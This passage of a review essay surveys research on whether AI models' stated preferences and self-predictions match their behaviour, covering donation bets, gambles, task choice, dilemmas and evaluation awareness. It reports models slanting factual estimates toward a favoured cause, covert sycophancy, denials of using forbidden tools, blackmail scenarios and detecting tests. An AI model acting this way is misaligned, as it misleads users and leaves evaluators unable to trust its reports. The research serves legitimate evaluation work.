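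| Plea for effort instead of none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes had no reliable effect for any model on any task, but the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. For example, the plea made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

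Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several simple explanations. A larger gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help. The models could have done better than they did with the plain prompt, because the plea for effort easily beat it, but the preferred outcomes did not improve their work.

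This is strong evidence that such promises don't improve these models' writing, and the interval excludes all but a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman go further and conclude that the preferences have no incentive value. But the sponsor was fictional, so the models may have cared about the outcome without believing it would happen. Even a model that believed the promise couldn't know whether extra effort would change which entry won. The plea for effort doesn't settle this, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a model can follow one without believing in a prize.

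The harmful causes are more informative because their effect shows that models respond to a consequence they have only read about. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the weaker writing may reflect a learned reluctance to help rather than a calculation about where the money would go.

### Donations that change an estimate

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found large effects from a promise that was also fictitious. They asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the prompt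 mentioned no bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would give an estimate that favored the good cause half the time.

The researchers measured bias on a scale where 0 means half of the estimates are on the good side and 1 means all of them are. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, or 90% of estimates on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58%. In one run, an estimate below 40 million spots helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

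The bias remained when the researchers named UNICEF as the good cause or removed the bad one. It was at or near its highest even when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Adding a note that the prompt was an evaluation reduced the bias on average, which suggests that part of the effect depends on how far a model treats the story as real. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the figures are not a fair ranking of developers.

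These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. In the bet, the number determines where the money goes, and changing it takes no extra skill, whereas a competition entry has to be better than its rivals by some unknown amount. The bet is also between a good outcome and a bad one. The harmful causes, which offered a similar contrast, did affect the writing, but the preferred and less preferred outcomes were often two versions of the same good deed. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to reconcile. Models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient, so we can't conclude that a model's preferences never affect how hard it works.

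The bet also shows that consequences can make answers less truthful. Carson and Groves's result applies to a respondent who reports a preference in a vote that affects only the thing they are asked about. A giraffe estimate is a report of fact, and attaching a donation to it gives the model a reason to misreport that fact. An evaluator who wants an honest delivery figure should not add that the manager will lose her job if it is below 95%, although adding this would be a good way to test whether the model falsifies figures under pressure.

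### Gambles with something at stake

Imaginary stakes might also change how cautious a model is. People usually take fewer risks when the money is real. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that goes by the average payoff switches at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

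At first the tokens were worth nothing. Then a short explanation assigned them a value. If the model was playing for itself or another AI system, more tokens would bring more processors or steer later responses more strongly toward helpful behavior. If it was playing for a person, each token was worth $10.

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them toward caution. Most shifts were modest. Gemini 3.8 Flash switched 0.67 tokens earlier when a person stood to gain money, but did not respond to processors or steering. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences. It may not have treated the explanation as true, or it may have calculated only the average payoff, which is the same whatever a token buys.

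How much these shifts mean depends on how easily a model's choices change for no good reason, and the paper contradicts itself on this point. The text describes Claude Opus 5 as much more stable than the other models, but the table shows it was the least stable of the four tested. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, Opus 5's switching point had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also describes near-zero instability in the other models.

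Sentences that should have made no difference moved Opus 5's switching point by about 0.9 tokens, even after the researchers left out the most extreme fifth of the variants. Its response to a sentence about processors could therefore be partly due to the presence of an extra sentence, whatever its content. The same sentences moved Gemini by only 0.001 tokens, so its shift of 0.67 when a person's money was at stake is much better evidence that the consequence itself mattered. A useful control would be to add a sentence of similar length that mentions no consequence.

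Mikaelson and colleagues also compared abstract gambles with detailed stories to test whether risk attitudes carry over from hypothetical to real choices. In one story, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a steady return and a riskier one with a higher average. In another, it chooses between two sets of rules about how many decisions it may make without human review. The researchers carried out none of these choices and take no position on whether any model treated them as real, so the comparison is between less and more detailed scenarios.

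Most models treated the stories much like bare numbers. GPT-5.6 and Gemini became strongly cautious only about the pension fund. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 stories, most of all when its own autonomy or influence was at stake. It chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, although the gamble averages 45. In its explanation, it wrote that human oversight catches its errors and that it doesn't value independence for its own sake. After the researchers adjusted for the size and spread of the payoffs, nine of the 13 stories still made Opus 5 more cautious, while its token gambles stayed close to what would be expected from the numbers alone.

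For Opus 5, then, the surrounding situation mattered more than the prize. An evaluator who inferred its attitude to risk from token gambles would have misjudged what it does with a pension fund in the story, and adding an imaginary reward to the tokens would not have corrected the error. But we don't know whether its caution in the stories was more truthful, because nobody has compared these answers with how Opus 5 handles real funds or real limits on its autonomy.

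The newer Opus 5.5 could not be scored in the same way because it often gave no answer. A safety filter blocked every request in which the model played for itself, even when the tokens were worthless. In the story about autonomy, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the safe option was. The few answers that get past such a filter are poor evidence of the model's attitude to risk, just as survey results are poor evidence of public opinion when most people refuse to take part.

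### Tasks that the model has to do

Evaluators can't give a model money, but they can make it do what it chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to start on that task. The consequence comes in the same response, so the model doesn't have to trust the evaluator to follow through later.

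Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han, who compared a model's general principles with its choices in a scenario where it controlled a trolley, and called the choices "revealed preferences". The trolley was imaginary, so by Wang and colleagues' standard both the principles and the choices were only stated preferences.

In the first of their own experiments, models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some jobs were tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. For the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. This difference was larger in models with greater general ability. A preference for writing less can't explain it, because that would apply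 equally to creative jobs.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. Nearly every model most preferred the reflective questions that the researchers had built from what models write when they can write anything. Models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They would pick such a question over a similar one without this feature an estimated 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids the awkward truth by answering something else. The result doesn't show how often models deceive users, because a chatbot that can't choose its questions might still answer them truthfully.

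In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) without telling the models. Because a model couldn't know about the limit, it chose as if it would have to finish the job, which makes the method sound for a single test. But the evaluators also broke their word in a small way, and a later model could learn this from the paper.

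Having to do the task it picks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model chooses carefully, since several models favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and removed this effect from their scores. In six or seven of the 20 models, it was strong enough that, between two equally attractive tasks, the one in the favored position had at least a 76% chance of being chosen. When the researchers excluded those models, the evidence that more capable models choose more consistently became weaker for the Quora questions and disappeared for the professional tasks.

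Wang and colleagues argue that their method is incentive-compatible, because a model that misreports its preference gets the task it likes less. That holds if the task it gets matters to the model, and the main evidence for this is the pattern of choices itself. This evidence is fairly persuasive, because models from different companies make many of the same choices and no developer has an obvious reason to train an aversion to dull work. But a trained habit of picking certain kinds of text would produce the same pattern, whether or not the model then had to do the task it picked.

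The experiments also don't show whether consequences made the answers more truthful, because the models never faced the same choices without having to do the work. The card show experiment suggests how to add that comparison. An evaluator could offer the same pairs of tasks and tell the model that it will have to do the one it picks with a probability of 100%, 50%, 20% or zero, then draw a random number to decide whether it does. If the choices agreed at every probability above zero but differed at zero, models would be following the pattern that Carson and Groves predicted for people. If they agreed at zero as well, evaluators could ask models to choose without making them do the tasks.

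## Can a model say what it would do?

It can seem that a language model's actions could not differ from what it says it would do. A person who says she would return a lost wallet only has to speak, whereas returning it means a trip to the police station. A model takes in text and produces text whether it is answering a question or writing a command to edit a spreadsheet.

This objection is right about effort. Relabelling a late delivery takes a model little more work than writing that it would, so one likely cause of the gap between what people say and what they do largely disappears for models. But a model's output depends on its input, and a description of a situation gives the model different text from the situation itself. For example, a question about relabelling deliveries suggests an idea that the inbox and spreadsheet in the actual task don't.

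Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe two ways a model's answers could still be informative. On the direct reading, a description puts the model in the same internal state as the real situation would, so it answers as it would act. The objection holds only if this reading is true, but models often change their answers when only irrelevant wording changes, so a short description and a full inbox are unlikely to have the same effect. On the indirect reading, the model treats the question as hypothetical and correctly predicts its own behavior, as a self-aware survey respondent would.

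### From a questionnaire to an agent

Anyone who infers a model's general safety from a questionnaire makes two assumptions. The first, scaffold-generalization, is that the model's answers about described situations carry over to its behavior when it works as an agent, with tools and memory. The second, situation-generalization, is that its behavior in the situations tested carries over to the others it will encounter.

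Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue mainly against the first. They name four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a deployed agent, and cite earlier experiments on each.

| Difference | Example of the evidence | What the example measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Irrelevant changes in wording alter models' answers | Stability of answers |
| Available actions | With tools, a model got 27.3% on a set of time-related questions; similar and larger models without tools got 3.9% and 0.8% | Ability |
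| Interaction | An attack that escalated over several turns succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of attempts | Resistance to attack |
| Processing | Software that organised a model's reasoning raised its success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74% | Ability |

Two of the four examples concern what a model can do, although the paper separates ability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. An agent that solves more puzzles than a chatbot may be no more or less honest. The best evidence on propensity comes from studies that compared the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. Models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

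These results show that scaffold-generalization can fail, but not how often or by how much. They also come from comparing a chatbot's conduct with an agent's, rather than a model's answer about a situation with its conduct in that situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young have good reason to ask questionnaire designers to prove that models' answers predict what agents do. Their stronger claim, that questionnaires are "essentially invalid" as measures of broad tendencies, goes beyond the evidence.

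This evidence is less informative about whether a model will behave the same way in other situations, which is a problem for agent tests too. A few test drives can show that a car is safe because it will respond to the brakes in much the same way on other roads. Nobody can assume that a language model will behave as consistently, and a few severe failures can outweigh many harmless responses.

The indirect reading also assumes that the model has reliable information about how it would act and that it reports this information honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt both assumptions. Developers collect the text for a model's initial training before the model exists, so the text contains no record of its behavior. Later training does little to teach it to predict itself, and it normally keeps no memory of earlier conversations. They concede that models have shown limited self-knowledge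 after extra training, for example by reporting that they tend to write insecure code. Comparing models' predictions with their measured behavior would settle the matter.

### Nine tests of self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison on nine behavioral evaluations. Four used ordinary questions to test whether a model discriminated between applicants, answered exam questions correctly, gave in to a user's pushback, or chose a wrong answer because it earned more points. A fifth tested whether it lied under pressure. The other four used longer scenarios, many with tools, to test whether it used a forbidden tool, broke an airline's rules, handed a customer over to a human, or committed harmful acts such as blackmail. The twelve model entries came from six labs. Six entries were smaller models, and the rest were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without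 reasoning.

In the pushback test, for example, the model answers 20 exam questions in each academic subject, and a user then insists on a different option. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model gives up. The researchers also ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in this situation, then correlate the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

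| Information available | Whose behavior the question is about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to a different model | The tested model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
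| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | No question asked | 0.53 |

When models saw only a description, their predictions had almost no relationship with their behavior. Seeing the exact items helped, but a correlation of 0.24 in a single evaluation would account for only about 6% of the variation between conditions (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Random error in the measured rates explains only part of this weakness, because the median prediction from exact items reached just 27% of the correlation that a perfect predictor could have achieved.

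Predicting its own behavior is harder for a model on some evaluations than on others. In the agent tasks, the model saw only the opening of the episode and had to foresee a long interaction. On the exam questions, it had to predict both its answer and whether that answer would be right. All the situations were invented, so the study can't show how well self-predictions match behavior in deployment. But a model that can't predict its behavior on a test it has just read is unlikely to do better on work that nobody has described to it.

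### Why researchers also need to ask about other AI systems

Suppose a model predicts that it would relabel more late deliveries when the manager's bonus depends on the target, and a test confirms this. The model may have information about its own tendencies, or it may have learned from its training text that AI systems bend rules under pressure and be right about itself only because most models behave alike. Without a control, the match between prediction and behavior can't distinguish these explanations.

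The generic-agent control gives the model the same information but replaces "you" with "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, asking about "you" should produce better predictions. But with the exact items, self-prediction scored 0.03 lower than the generic question, with an interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Each model's answers also predicted other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

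About 97% of the reliably measurable variation in obeying the airline's rules was specific to a model, compared with only about 4% for exam accuracy, because all models find the same subjects hard. Some of the model-specific variation may be impossible for any model to report, but the failure can't be due to all models behaving identically.

One objection to the control is that a model asked about AI agents might imagine itself. To address this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. The question about the model itself and the generic question then did about equally well when models saw the exact items (0.37 and 0.38, on the data used for development). Both did badly when models saw only a description (0.07 and 0.06). The generic question's earlier advantage in that condition therefore depended partly on wording, and the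 safer conclusion is that asking about the model itself adds nothing.

They also checked whether the difference between a model's two answers predicted its behavior. A model that says it would give in more often than AI agents generally do should give in more often than other models. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Models may still have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for other models' measured behavior, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation with its own behavior (0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20), though this could also come from reading the items well. People don't show much more self-knowledge, since strangers' predictions in the voting study were almost as good as people's own.

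Newer and larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the three frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a useful improvement is still possible.

### Flattery or ignorance?

Many of the answers were flat denials. On the test of misuse under pressure, every model said it would not use the forbidden tool in any condition, but most did use it in some. On average, the rates that models reported from a description were 19 percentage points below the measured rates.

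Blandfort and Pawar found that the word "you" accounts for much of this. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher when given a description. Models therefore rated themselves more favorably in both cases, much as people expect to behave better than others.

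| Question | Average bias (points) | Average size of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, about itself | −19 | 25 |
| Description, about AI agents | −7 | 27 |
| Exact items, about itself | −9 | 23 |
| Exact items, about AI agents | −2 | 24 |

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question with the exact items as the best calibrated. It has the smallest average bias because predictions that are too high cancel others that are too low, but its typical error is no smaller than that of the other questions. When the behavior was choosing wrong answers that earn more points, the generic question based on a description overstated the rate by 31 percentage points, while the self-question understated it by only 2. An evaluator who needs a rate for one behavior gains little from switching questions.

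Telling models more about the measurement could make the denials worse. When the prompt spelled out that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points, a small Gemini model's average prediction of its own rate fell from 75% to zero, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%.

The models might know how often they show a behavior and hide it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar gave six of the smaller models a list experiment, which asked them only how many behaviors on a list applied to them. The resulting estimates did not correlate with behavior on the four evaluations tested (correlation 0.00, interval −0.09 to 0.10), even though this method used about half of all the researchers' prediction calls.

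This suggests ignorance more than concealment, but a list protects a respondent only if the respondent treats the count as safe and adds up its answers truthfully. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. One result favors concealment. When a prompt was written in slang and included a remark that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying everything on the misuse test, and its answers then correlated with its behavior at 0.47. Other models gave only denials or noise in response to the same prompt.

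The average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22 when models, instead of giving a rate, read two descriptions and said in which situation they would be more likely to act. Models may find comparisons easier, or the format may avoid the denial because neither choice requires them to say how often they misbehave. An evaluator can use the format to rank situations but not to estimate a rate.

Training can teach a model to describe its own behavior, but it can also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B on records of how much more often it agreed with a statement when agreeing meant answering "yes". Its self-predictions then correlated with its new behavior at 0.93, up from 0.46 before training. They correlated with the behavior in the records at only 0.74, because the training had shifted its answers. A Gemma model's behavior shifted much less, and its self-predictions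 came close to matching both its recorded and its new behavior. The skill did not carry over broadly to other behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something about its next reply because it computes that reply anyway, whereas no single computation contains a rate across many situations.

### New scenarios from the same description

If asking a model what it would do fails, an evaluator can write new scenarios and watch what it does. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 turn each description into 25 short scripts, ran the tested model twice on each script, and had another model grade the results. This was the most expensive method in the study, and it predicted behavior on the original evaluations poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14. Showing GPT-5.5 the original items did not help (0.11), although it had seemed to help during development.

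This result is direct evidence against situation-generalization. The new scripts and the original tests had the same description and used the same model, yet the conditions that produced misconduct in one often didn't in the other. The new scripts produced less misconduct than the original tests, so they may have been poor scripts, and the result doesn't show that every new scenario would predict as badly.

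The scripts did work for the tests of blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, where the correlation was 0.56. Giving the script writer the original material cut the correlation to 0.27. The writer then copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the conflict that led to misconduct. Models behaved well in nearly all these copies of the lethal scenario, although their misconduct rates in the original were as high as 85%. The scripts written from only a description went straight to the decision.

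### Abstract values and choices in dilemmas

Other researchers compare a model's general principles with its choices in particular cases. For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete variants. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then said a self-driving car should swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of five, but not to hit two instead of five. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

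Some of these differences are not contradictions. A respondent who would sacrifice one person to save five doesn't have to sacrifice two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about human behavior. In the concrete version, the model is told that it is Kate and asked whether it likes David or Jason. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still pick the richer man as Kate, because its first answer didn't state a preference of its own.

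The "revealed preferences" in these experiments are still answers to hypothetical questions, so the experiments compare the preferences a model states in general terms with those it states about specific cases. They can show that a model's principles are a poor guide to its answers about cases, but not whether either predicts what the model does. Testing that would require choices the model has to carry out.

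The same is true of AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025). Chiu, Wang and colleagues built it to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. They started from short questions, including the one in their title, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each into detailed stories addressed to "you". Each option favors certain values, which gain points when a model chooses that option and lose points when it chooses the other, as in chess ratings.

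Chiu and colleagues found that the value rankings they drew from the dilemmas predicted models' risky behavior on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This test is closer to real conduct than another dilemma would be, because a model that complies with a request produces the harmful text. But Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that the link comes from comparing different models. It may help to identify the riskier of two models, but it doesn't show in which situations either will misbehave.

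Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much such comparisons depend on the permitted answers. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, used the answers to rank all 16 values, and compared this ranking with the one from AIRiskDilemmas. Models had to choose one of the two values in one version, while in another they could also answer that the values were equally important or that it depends.

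| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May abstain | Must choose | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May abstain | May abstain | Near zero or negative for many models |

Abstention raised the correlation at first because the researchers left neutral answers out of the ranking. A model forced to choose between two values it treats alike may pick one because of its position or wording, which adds noise. When it can abstain, the ranking mostly reflects its clear priorities. But models gave neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the abstract questions, so a correlation of 0.7 may be based on only a minority of the comparisons.

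In the dilemmas, the same option left too few decisions to rank a model's values reliably. A model that abstains in 98% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 60 decisions from which to order 16 values. The near-zero correlations, like the correlation of 0.7, therefore don't show whether models act on their principles. Gu and colleagues had the same problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed neutral on 84% of their general questions, and dropped it from the comparison.

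An evaluator should report how often a model abstains, because abstaining may be what it would do in practice. An agent that is unsure about relabelling deliveries can often ask the manager, and a forced choice would hide that it would do so. But if the report is due at five and the manager doesn't answer, waiting also has consequences, and a forced choice may be the better test.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before it answered the dilemmas. If the models held these principles but failed to apply them, the reminder should have brought their answers closer to their stated rankings. It did for a few models, but the answers of many others moved further away, including those of models in the Claude family.

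Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison, because a choice implies a trade-off. Suppose the probability that a patient is ill is p. Treating a healthy patient as ill has a cost F, and missing an illness has a cost M. Diagnosing the illness is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

A model that says a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%. If it does so only above 50%, its choices imply that the two errors are equally bad. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this logic to four diagnostic tasks, with deferring the decision as a third option. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout all struggled to describe the trade-offs that their choices implied. The method relies on the model's own estimate of the probability, so an inaccurate estimate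 could look like a mistaken account of its values, but other ways of obtaining the estimates gave similar results. These patients were also cases on paper, so the study shows that models describe their own hypothetical choices badly.

Games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used those estimates to predict play in the final round, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

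### Where stated preferences did predict behavior

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, obtained the results that most support asking models as a way to predict their behavior. They had five frontier models from two companies choose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities that could receive donations and, for each model, ranked the entities by how often it chose them. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the same models for help. The researchers never told the models to act on their preferences.

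| Behavior | Relationship with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on a reading test where right answers earn a donation | Two models better for preferred entities, one worse, two unaffected |
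| Success on longer agent tasks | No effect found |

The correlations for advice are less impressive than they look, because asking a model which of two entities it prefers is almost the same as asking which one a user should support. The user's message also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the model to use its own preferences. But chatbots really do give advice, and the recommendation is itself the act, so in this case answering and acting are nearly the same for a model.

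The refusals are a more independent test, because the model expresses the preference by not answering. But a preference may not have caused the refusals. Models may rank controversial organisations lower, and also avoid giving advice about them, simply because the organisations are controversial.

Accuracy on the reading test differed by less than one percentage point, according to the institute's summary of the study by Slama and colleagues. This result and the null result on agent tasks agree with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models had consistent preferences between outcomes but didn't write better to bring about the ones they preferred.

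The results fit the rule Ajzen and Fishbein proposed for people, that a question predicts an act best when the two match closely. The question matched the act almost perfectly for advice, less closely for refusals, and weakly for reading tests and agent tasks. However, a model can change its advice by writing a different name, while doing better on a hard task takes skill it may not have. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a closer match from the effect of the greater freedom a model has when it gives advice.

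## Do models act differently when they take a scenario for a test?

Language models refuse harmful requests more often when the prompt states that they are being tested. It is much less clear whether their behavior changes, and in which direction, when they suspect a test without being told. Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s, because people in experiments know they are being studied.

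### The good subject

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes two groups of acquaintances who were asked to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do a favor typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?"

Orne's team then looked for a task so pointless that people would give up. They handed each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, and left the room. Participants were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. They kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear up each sheet they finished. These trials were informal, with three or four people per group.

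Orne concluded that participants want the study to succeed. They try to be "good subjects" by working out what the researcher hopes to find and acting accordingly. The resulting change in their responses is called a demand effect. Orne suspected that subtle cues have the most influence, because people who notice an obvious cue may answer against it in an effort to be honest.

In one of his own experiments, an effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. This result is consistent with a demand effect but doesn't prove one. People who pay close attention may both guess the hypothesis and respond more strongly to the treatment, and people who notice their own response may infer the hypothesis from it. To rule out these explanations, the researcher has to choose at random which participants learn the hypothesis.

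### Bounding a demand effect with deliberate hints

Researchers can't stop participants from guessing what the researchers expect, but they can state an expectation and measure how much it changes the answers. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed this method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to do more of something than they normally would. Others read that the researchers expect them to do less.

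Suppose a survey asks managers whether they would relabel late deliveries to reach a target, and half of them read that their bonus depends on it. With invented figures, the answers are:

| Managers who say they would relabel | Hint: we expect less | No hint | Hint: we expect more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus depends on the target | 24% | 28% | 33% |
| No bonus at stake | 8% | 10% | 13% |

If the hints are stronger than any cue already in the survey, the rate free of demand effects lies between the two hinted rates. That is 24% to 33% with a bonus and 8% to 13% without one. The effect of the bonus then lies between the two most extreme differences:

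lowest: 24 − 13 = 11 points

highest: 33 − 8 = 25 points

The managers' wish to please the researchers can't explain the whole effect, because even the lowest value is well above zero. But the size of the effect is less certain than either rate, because its bounds combine the uncertainty of both rates.

The method assumes that the hints move the average answer in the direction they point, and that participants learn more about the researchers' wishes from the hints than from the rest of the survey. De Quidt and colleagues tested the first assumption by having people make the same choice before and after a strong hint. About 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way. Nobody can test the second directly, because nobody can observe answers that are free of demand. The bounds also cover only errors caused by demand, not those of managers who are sincerely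 wrong about themselves.

In experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or investing it, the two opposite hints moved average choices apart by 0.13 standard deviations. Stronger hints, which told participants they would "do us a favor" by choosing more or less, moved average choices apart by 0.6 standard deviations. People who made hypothetical choices were about as sensitive to the hints as people who played for money, so demand effects probably don't explain much of the gap between hypothetical and real choices.

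The researchers also bounded the effect of performance pay on a dull task, pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The bounds were 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the mild hints and 0.23 to 1.21 with the strong ones. The conclusion that pay increases effort held even with the strong hints, but the size of the effect became very uncertain.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, used similar hints in five political science designs with more than 12,000 respondents. In one design, respondents chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. The researchers told some that people were expected to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and told others the opposite. The hints did not change the effects the experiments measured. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average, though it did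 in some experiments.

Many respondents failed to identify the hypothesis even after reading it, which helps to explain this result. Respondents who see only one version, as in the Austrian pay study, also have trouble identifying the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson did not test whether the hints changed the overall level of the answers, and a shift of the same size in every version would not change the measured effects.

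Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to produce false results by giving strong opposing hints to the two groups they were comparing. In a laboratory and on two online platforms, they could not remove or reverse any of four well-known effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude that the likely impact is limited. In studies of people, then, demand effects may modestly distort measured rates but are less likely to change the direction of an effect.

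### Four meanings of evaluation awareness

Evaluators of AI models mostly worry that a model will behave better in a safety test than in real use. This is closer to a person's wish to look good than to the behavior of Orne's good subject, who might misbehave to help a researcher looking for misconduct. Evaluators call the underlying ability or tendency evaluation awareness, but they use the term for several things that need to be measured separately.

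| Question | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Can the model recognize a test? | Ask it to sort transcripts into tests and real use |
| Does it mention a test without being asked? | Search its reasoning and replies |
| Does its internal activity differ in tests? | Train a simple classifier on the numbers it computes |
| Does its conduct change? | Give it the same request with different statements about testing |

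Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation, so a model's high score on one measure is poor evidence of how it would score on the others.

Nayan and colleagues had 37 models classify chat transcripts as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it ten times larger did.

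Much of this skill consisted of recognizing the format of an exam. A second experiment varied format and purpose independently, as a factorial survey does with the features of a vignette, so some tests looked like casual chat and some ordinary requests looked like exam questions. The best score fell to 0.622, and a Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied more capable models in simulated office work. They took programming tasks that their colleagues had given to an AI assistant and repeated them in a simulation. Then they showed three Claude models from 2025 a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But the models readily picked out simulations in which the task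 gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high.

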